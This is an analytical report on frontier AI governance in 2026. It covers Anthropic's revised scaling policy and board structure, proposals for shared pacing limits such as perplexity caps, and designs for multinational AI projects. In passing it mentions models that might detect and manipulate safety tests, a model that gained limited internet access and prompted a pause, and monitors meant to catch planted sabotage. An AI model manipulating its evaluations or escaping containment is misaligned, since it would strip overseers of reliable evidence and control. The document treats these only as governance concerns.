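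*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust also lacked its board majority in early October 2026, because one of its four seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie.

### The original pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company would stop developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level. Firstpost quotes Anthropic's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", where scaling means training larger and more capable models.

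In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of changes. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That may be true, but the imaginary three-country laboratory lost its twelve weeks of testing in the same way, by loosening the rule after practice had slipped a little.

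| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets safety levels and the pledge to pause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Allows six months between tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and splits the one for AI research in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | No longer requires the stricter security standard to stop sophisticated insiders |
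| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pledge to pause and adds safety roadmaps, risk reports and outside review |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against people who want help making chemical or biological weapons, and it kept similar internal rules on accountability. It replaced the pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes as "not hard commitments". It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and to seek independent reviews of these reports.

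The largest change was to separate the precautions Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from those it promises to take itself.

| What the AI can do | Recommended for every developer | Planned by Anthropic alone |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous | Keep or improve existing protections; expects to meet the recommendation |
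| Help expert teams make new and far deadlier weapons | The same argument, but for well-resourced groups | Apply existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers; gives no forecast of meeting the recommendation |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | A strong argument that it won't | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk; expects to meet the recommendation |
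| Double the pace of AI progress | A strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor malicious staff could misuse it, and that it lacks dangerous goals | Security research, logs of all critical development work, and tests of the model's behaviour; offers no guarantee |

Anthropic therefore promises least in the last row, where the danger could grow fastest. It wrote that it could not "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it couldn't make the required safeguards work.

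Anthropic gave up its pledge when the pledge was closer to mattering than it had been in 2023. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its newest models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that such judgements were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to make a detailed case about the risks, not necessarily to pause.

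### A promise that depends on everyone else's

Anthropic's reason was that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused while others went on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider in which the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

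In Gan's model, one laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a common limit, which partly supports this argument. But the argument assumes a pause long enough for less careful rivals to take the lead. A company that is six months ahead and pauses for three is still ahead when it resumes, if its rivals don't speed up. Anthropic could have limited the length of the pause, or tied it to the size of its lead, instead of dropping the requirement altogether.

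The new policy does contain conditional commitments. Anthropic says it will follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such a promise offers rivals Anthropic's restraint in return for their own, which the old pledge could not do because it committed Anthropic to stop regardless of what they did.

The pledge's weakness is that everyone can keep it while nobody pauses. If two companies each promise to pause if the other does, they both keep their word whether both pause or neither does. As in the stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

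More rivals make the condition harder to meet. Suppose Anthropic must be sure that four other developers will follow the recommendations, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If those chances are independent, there is only a 66% chance that all four comply. Anthropic also has to verify their compliance, which is difficult when companies keep their research secret. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, and its later proposals for pacing AI development also depend on joint action.

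In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported a blunter objection common among close observers: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" By July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a retreat across the industry. Anthropic's example may not have caused it, since the other companies faced the same competition. But any of them can use Anthropic's reasoning, and each company that does makes it a more accurate excuse for the next.

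### Risk reports and outside review

The new policy has at least opened Anthropic to informed scrutiny. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, examined the section on AI that automates research in the company's February risk report. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

The next report, in August, was 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic raised its rating of the first risk from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

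If the same evidence can support either rating, choosing between them takes some judgement, and Anthropic is judging its own models. A promise to pause, conditional or not, does little good if the company can't tell when to keep it. Anthropic had conceded part of this problem in its February policy, where it declined to give guarantees about models that might learn to detect and manipulate tests.

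### The resignation and the public statement

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). One researcher's account cannot show how a whole company makes decisions, but Coxon could compare the two from experience, and he did not present either as the responsible one.

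On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, announced a signed statement with broader criticism of the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that served its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

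Anthropic's S-1 filing supports the accusation of racing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making self-improving AI the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without such AI. The accusation that it acted "quietly" is less fair, at least for February, when the company published the new policy and explained it the same day.

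The signatories included Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns against building superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. They could agree that Anthropic's reputation was undeserved, but they were unlikely to agree on what it should do instead. Some signatories had founded other AI companies.

Anthropic's published defence, set out in its policy, is that a careful developer does more good by working at the frontier than by staying away from it. In April it added that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This answers critics who say Anthropic has ruled out pausing, but not those who object that it is no longer obliged to pause.

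### What the share sale did to the trust

The share sale left the trust with four of the seven board seats. But the founders gained a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, enough to choose the other three directors, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Before the sale, ordinary shareholders elected two of those directors and large private investors elected one.

The trust's share does not expire, but the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in the company that holds it (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Public shareholders have almost no say, and the shares held by Amazon and Google carry no general votes. On paper, Anthropic's directors are better protected from impatient investors than OpenAI's, whom shareholders can remove by a two-thirds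 vote.

The founders and employees of Anthropic may have more power over its Long-Term Benefit Trust than investors do. In 2023 the company said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticised this provision. Mowshowitz concludes from the 2026 filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

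Such a provision could protect the company from trustees who behaved badly. But many of the people who could use it own shares. Each founder has about 240 million, worth some $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, so a pause that lowered the price by a tenth would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which reduces their incentive to oppose a pause but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's staff could also have a vote, rather than having to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023 to defeat their directors.

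The trust also depends on who serves on it. Its four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look suited to good corporate governance, but not specifically to AI safety. Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

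The sale brought Anthropic about $117 billion, on top of the roughly $131 billion it already had. About $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, mostly for computing, falls due in the year from 30 September. Even without sales of existing models, Anthropic has more than three times the money it needs to cover that year's commitments, so it could afford a pause of a few months. A long pause would be harder because it needs to keep growing to meet its total commitments of about $900 billion.

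### Drift or an open change?

Anthropic changed the wording openly, dating the new policy, giving its reasons and keeping the earlier versions online. But employees who had joined because of the pledge could object only by persuading their managers or leaving, and the public had no vote. The published reasons also don't show whether Anthropic is still trying to reduce the total danger by means better suited to a race, or whether commercial success has become the aim and the race a convenient justification.

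If Anthropic held back an important model for safety reasons while a rival took its customers, commercial motives would not easily explain the decision. Years without such a delay would suggest drift only if outside reviewers could confirm that some of its models had been dangerous enough to justify one. Anthropic's response to rivals who offer to stop would be even more informative. Its stated objection is to stopping alone, so it should accept a verifiable common limit even when it is in the lead and has the most to lose.

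In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two of the goals in its roadmap, launching several ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report. These were easy to achieve, since the company only had to start the projects, not make them work. It then set more detailed goals for the projects. Anthropic says it will try not to lower its goals merely because it cannot meet them. Outsiders can check whether it has lowered them by comparing successive roadmaps.

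The trustees could provide evidence too. They can now request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, so they could choose demanding or lenient ones. They could also press Anthropic to publish the agreement that governs the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported in October that the agreement's terms were still undisclosed, so outsiders couldn't check exactly who can change the trust's powers, or by how large a majority.

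## Agreements between rival AI companies

Rival AI companies can agree on safety rules and still keep their own models, staff and shareholders. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it did not want to stop alone, and an agreement among rivals would address that objection. By early December 2026, the leading companies had exchanged several proposals for common limits but had not adopted any.

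### The 2019 case for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) described the temptation to cut corners in a race as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if they all took care. Drug companies also want to be first to market, but regulation and liability limit how far their safety standards fall.

All three researchers worked at OpenAI. They used "cooperation" to mean taking acceptable precautions, expecting others to do the same, while still competing on everything else. They identified five factors that make it more likely. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's summary, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). The last column adds invented payoffs for two companies.

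| Factor | Meaning | Example | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to take care | Companies reveal what they spend on safety | Probability p |
| Shared upside | Both gain if both take care | Fewer accidents and less misuse | 5 each |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if its rival is careless | Makers of electronics with lead solder can't undercut others in the EU, which bars their products | −4 for the careful one |
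| Low advantage | A careless company gains little over a careful rival | A non-standard USB plug fits few devices | 4 for the careless one |
| Shared downside | Both lose if both are careless | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies set up their own inspectorate | −2 each |

Let p be the probability that the rival is careful. With these payoffs, a careful company can expect 5p − 4(1 − p) and a careless one 4p − 2(1 − p), so being careful is better only if p is above two thirds. If a safety standard reduces the loss from being the only careful company from 4 to 3, p only has to be above one half. But if carelessness earned 6 against a careful rival, it would be the better choice even for a company that fully trusted its rival to be careful.

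Askell and colleagues recommended that companies correct mistaken beliefs about the scope for cooperation, do safety research together, open their work to outside oversight and reward high standards. They also warned that very rapid progress could turn a repeated game into a one-shot game. A company that expects no later rounds has less reason to fear retaliation.

### Early commitments

In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on testing and helps members share information about threats. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

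METR counted twelve companies with published safety policies in 2025, but each company set its own thresholds and judged its own compliance. In a progress report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described an internal advisory group and its board's safety committee. A rival could not tell from this how cautious OpenAI would be when a delay was expensive.

### From the July letter to the November proposals

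In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that frontier laboratories should agree on shared safety principles. The following July, employees of rival companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), it had 1,134 signatures on its first day, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories asked for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted laboratories to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government became involved.

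On 9 September, Lehane (2026) promised in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI would work with other laboratories on standards "with or without government support". He also wanted international standards for when development should slow or stop.

OpenAI slowed down twice on its own. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A leading company can evidently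 stop for a week or two without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI was repairing its own containment and could restart once that was done, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether it would stop alone for a year.

On 23 September, three days into the second pause, Sam Altman spoke at the UN Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he added (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

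Six days later OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). They agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny, and the White House was considering making the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies did commit to establishing safety standards, and Altman later presented OpenAI's proposed measure of progress as a way to do so.

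### Perplexity as a speedometer

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens that actually come next in a passage it has never seen. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, their geometric mean, is 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by this mean, so it is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

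Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. OpenAI measured it on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The logarithms below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives the corresponding perplexities, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

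| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, used in the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Future models from which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Small changes in the score accompany enormous changes in ability, so it is hard to decide where to set a limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, said that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. His comment appears in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

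### The parts of a limit

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. A working rule would need at least the five parts below.

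| Part | Invented example | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Log-perplexity on text that no company has seen | Perplexity |
| Limit | No model below 0.70 | None named |
| Safeguard needed to pass it | Monitors catch 95% of the sabotage that testers plant | People can still monitor what models do |
| Check | Auditors test each new model before its developer trains it further | Nobody named |
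| Consequence | A fine, or loss of access to new chips | None named |

Rivals would find the missing parts the hardest to settle. A low limit might never restrain anyone, while a high one could stop the leader and let the others catch up. A penalty also has to account for the chance of escaping it. If crossing the limit early is worth $10 billion to a company, and auditors catch half of all violations, only a fine above $20 billion would deter it. Companies could instead threaten to resume the race as soon as anyone cheated, which would need no court but would harm the public as well as the cheater.

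### Meeting the limit while the danger grows

Perplexity is a proxy for capability, and a company can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a signatory of the July letter, replied to Pachocki on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's own pretraining record and welcoming shared measures. But Kaplan (2026) explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning.

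OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that a perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between those two models.

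The limit might also push companies that can't improve pretraining to spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models with unintended aims. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

A company could also cheat on the measure itself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single such token in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. The model would therefore pass any limit that sets a minimum perplexity. An auditor would notice this trick, but subtler ones exist.

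Even honest companies would struggle to compare perplexity scores, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, its perplexity on that word is 2. If another treats the word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, even though both models gave the word the same overall probability. Calculating perplexity per character instead of per token would remove this particular difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test fairly easily.

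They worry more about progress that companies discover but do not use. Suppose every company stops at 0.70 for a year while its researchers find methods that would take a model to 0.62. When the limit ends or someone breaks it, a company could jump straight to 0.62, and so could a thief who stole the methods. The longer the limit lasts, the more a company gains by leaving, unless the agreement also restricts research into better methods.

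Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and companies could improve the rule later. Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to satisfy by accident or trickery, but the companies would have to agree on several limits instead of one, and on what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

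### Letting outsiders check

In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. The company also announced a plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents.

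In an early test of what companies can disclose while they remain rivals, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, since the details of a fast research programme are worth copying. But without that evidence, a competitor deciding whether to keep its side of an agreement would have to rely on METR's judgement.

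An auditor could report only whether a company had passed, if the limit were simple. Rivals would learn something even from that, and Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. A report could also fail to settle a dispute. METR and Anthropic's own researchers found that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations.

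### The competition-law problem

Competition law prohibits rivals from agreeing to give customers less. Askell and colleagues note that a price war is also a collective action problem for companies, and that the public benefits when they fail to solve it. A race that lowers safety is different because it harms third parties, but a court may find it hard to tell the two kinds of competition apart.

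If six companies agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for a better product, while the companies would save on training and sell their old models for longer. The agreement might prevent a disaster or simply protect profits. A sincere concern for safety is not necessarily a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

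Companies could reduce the legal risk by adopting limits separately, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan as one that laboratories could use individually. But each company would remain free to withdraw. Making each promise conditional on the others would make it worth keeping, but the promises would start to look like an agreement again.

A government could avoid the problem by setting the limit itself, in a law that would also bind companies that had refused to sign. OpenAI says it wants mandatory federal rules as well as voluntary standards. Large companies might still shape those rules to keep out smaller competitors. Lehane would address this by applying the rules only to the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, and Altman told the Security Council that standards should not lock in incumbents.

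### Why companies prefer limits to a merger

A company that accepts a limit keeps its customers and shareholders and can continue to compete. OpenAI's older promise goes further, since it would require OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it instead. A merger would require the companies to agree on a price, a chief executive and a common purpose, and competition authorities would probably object to it more strongly than to a shared standard.

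OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also gives a public reason, that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". This argument is serious and matches one of Forethought's hesitations about an exclusive project, but it also suits a company that hopes to stay ahead. Gan's model suggests that the companies' preference would leave the public only slightly worse off if they could enforce their limits, but their current proposals don't explain how they would do so.

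## Designs for a joint AI project

Researchers have designed several joint AI projects in enough detail to compare them, though no group of governments has adopted one of these designs as written. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the strictest design, in which a treaty body would be the only institution allowed to build advanced AI. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, described a civilian coalition in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that would begin with a few companies and countries and then grow.

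The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants a European "CERN for AI", and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) sets out how to run it. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), from the University of Oxford's AI governance group, is written for "bridge powers", countries that have good researchers and some computing power but cannot stay at the frontier alone. Forethought's design, by the philosopher William MacAskill, is "Intelsat for AGI", a body in which governments and companies would hold shares. Under a sixth plan, open global investment, ordinary companies would build AGI, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them.

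| Design | Members | Purpose | Votes and control | Work allowed outside | Benefits | Change and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | Build advanced AI as safely as possible | No voting rule | Nothing above a computing limit | Shared fairly among signatories | Limit falls over time; no exit rule |
| Civilian coalition | Companies and countries, few at first | Safe, secure AI in the global interest | Accountable to all humanity | Project aims to be far ahead of any other | Smaller versions of its models for the whole world | Membership grows; security comes before capability |
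| European CERN for AI | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Trustworthy AI, growth and security for Europe | Partly by investment; supermajority for major decisions | Other developers continue | Shared among contributors | Planned triggers for stricter oversight; members can expel |
| Bridge-power partnership | Mid-sized AI countries | Independence from American and Chinese AI | State oversight, independent managers; no voting rule | Other developers continue | Licences, equal or by contribution | Left to the founders |
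| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others buy in | AGI for all humanity, without destructive uses | By shareholding | Large training runs only with permission | Profits by investment; 10% of shares for cooperative countries | Two thirds can amend; no exit clause |
| Open global investment | Shareholders anywhere | AGI from companies with widely spread ownership | By class of share | Rivals continue, or governments hold them back | Dividends and taxes | Company law; holders can sell |

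MAGIC and the bridge-power plan have no voting rules, so their founders would have to negotiate the hardest part themselves.

### One label, two aims

People call for a "CERN for AI" for different purposes. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, once predicted that the world would need one to coordinate safety research, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post that argues against the idea. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, wanted Europe to pool resources as CERN does so that it could catch up with the leading countries and become "a global leader in AI innovation". *CERN for AI*, a proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, opens with this quote from her.

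Chatham House has asked whether the CERN model could serve a third purpose, helping countries govern AI through cooperation kept separate from politics. A commenter on the post, who drafted the reply with an AI model, reports that the Simon Institute, a think tank, counted 14 proposals and three existing projects under the CERN label.

Juijn and colleagues combine the two main aims. They start from Europe's lag behind the United States and China, but want the laboratory's core mission to be trustworthy AI. The laboratory would run three to ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as AI with a mathematical proof that it will stay within set limits. They advise against trying to beat American companies with the same methods, though it could also train conventional large models, which would earn money and give its staff experience.

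Trustworthy AI might sell well, in which case the aims of trustworthiness and competitiveness would support each other. But work on both requires the same limited supply of chips. Anyone can look up how a European model ranks against American ones, while progress on trustworthiness is much harder to see, so a director who needs results before the next budget would be tempted to prioritise improving the ranking.

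Petropoulos and colleagues try to protect the mission through how the laboratory is run. Each country would send a political representative to a governing board. A separate Mission Alignment Board of independent experts would audit the laboratory's strategy and publish part of its findings. This second board could only advise, so the governments could ignore it if most of them preferred growth.

Two other ideas look more promising. Members would agree in advance which signs of danger should trigger stricter oversight, so they would not have to invent rules in a crisis. They could also suspend a member's votes, cut off its access to sensitive technology and finally expel it, whereas ITER's members cannot expel anyone.

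### What Europe has paid for

In 2024 Juijn and colleagues estimated that a competitive laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, most of it for data centres. That is €10–12 billion a year, close to the €13.6 billion the EU spends annually on its whole research programme, Horizon Europe. The money would buy about 200,000 Nvidia "superchips", each with two AI processors, housed at no more than five sites.

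By December 2026 Europe had funded a much smaller project than the one proposed in 2024. The European Future AI Initiative, a new seven-country laboratory, starts with more than €1 billion and expects processor time equal to about 3% of the 400,000 processors in that proposal. The EU and its partners have budgeted more for EuroHPC, but its supercomputers serve many separate projects.

Larger sums have been committed but not yet turned into working machines. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put EU commitments to European computing projects at more than €20 billion. These projects included five "gigafactories" due by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips.

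The Centre for Future Generations thought another Commission initiative, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designed it well. But the Science|Business opinion piece *The European Commission is playing with words* judged that the Commission's initiatives fell far short of what Europe needs.

Juijn and colleagues argue that small investments in this field are riskier than large ones, because customers choose the best models and ignore the rest. If so, the new laboratory has little chance of catching up by training bigger models. It could still try the neglected methods, which cost less, and might then be more useful for safety than a larger laboratory that copied the leaders.

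### The plan for bridge powers

Abecassis and colleagues begin with the distribution of computing power. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. Other countries can buy American or Chinese AI and become dependent on it, or use less AI and fall behind. Openly released models reduce the problem, but the best of them trail the frontier, and security concerns may lead their makers to stop releasing them.

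Countries could avoid this choice by sharing the cost of training, which doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a leading training run will grow 2.4-fold each year, from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028. The computing cluster would cost another $20.6 billion. They warn that their projection method is unreliable. Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs to cost $5–10 billion as early as 2026.

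They also rely on researchers returning home. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in a country other than the United States or China. That count is generous, since it includes a French scientist who has settled in California and does not want to leave.

The partnership would run mostly on chips from American companies, so the United States could slow it down by restricting sales. It would also add a competitor. In the 2013 race model, when teams are fully hostile to each other, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. The added risk might be smaller if the partnership drew safety-minded researchers away from the leading companies, as its designers hope. But they present it mainly as a way to protect sovereignty, and they don't ask the leading companies to slow down.

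### Projects that would replace the race

MAGIC would end the race by law. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning any training run outside MAGIC that used more than 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the figure Juijn and colleagues give for GPT-4. Governments would order cloud companies to block larger runs and would control exports of AI chips. MAGIC would lower the limit as algorithms improved.

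MAGIC's scientists would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would build more capable models only after proving these safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough, which they could do because nobody else would be allowed to overtake them.

MAGIC's staff would face prison for leaks and could not work on similar AI after they left. These rules protect the technology, but they also remove two checks that mattered in earlier cases. Outside physicists would notice if CERN stopped publishing, and OpenAI's staff could defeat their board in 2023 because they had other jobs to go to. If MAGIC's managers lost interest in safety, its staff could not alert outsiders or leave for similar work. Hausenloy and colleagues also set aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

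Brundage emphasizes the order of the work more. His coalition would first develop highly secure chips and data centres, then do safety research together and agree on a plan for building AI that surpasses human intelligence. It would build that AI and distribute smaller versions of it around the world only after completing these steps. He reasons that if the partners pooled their best methods before they could protect them, thieves would soon have them too.

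He suggests dividing knowledge of the algorithms among teams, so that one leaker or departing partner couldn't take everything. But he concedes that this might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. His sequence would also be hard to follow if a competitor got close, because the partners could catch up fastest by skipping ahead to the building stage. He wrote that the main obstacle to the idea was the lack of a detailed plan that suited the interests of companies and countries.

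### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's plan is the most detailed on votes and ownership. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip industry. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member. The project would hire one or more companies to do the work.

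| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it didn't attack members and verifiably refrained from training models with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. In return, it would get some equity, access to the project's models and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude non-members that aren't in good standing from all AI-related trade.

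Countries would receive half of the 10% in equal shares and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, even India, the most populous, would receive only about 0.9% of the project's equity this way. A seat on the board would require more than 1% of the investment.

Most decisions would need only a simple majority of votes, which the United States would hold by itself. MacAskill thinks this would make decisions faster and give the United States a reason to join. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release it to the public, would need two thirds of the votes. In his main proposal they would also need the consent of two thirds of the founders, or six of nine, so any four of the other founders could block the United States.

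### Counting the votes

Companies and individuals can own shares in the project but cannot vote. MacAskill doesn't explain whether their shares count toward the total used to calculate a two-thirds majority. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares were excluded, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, just over two thirds.

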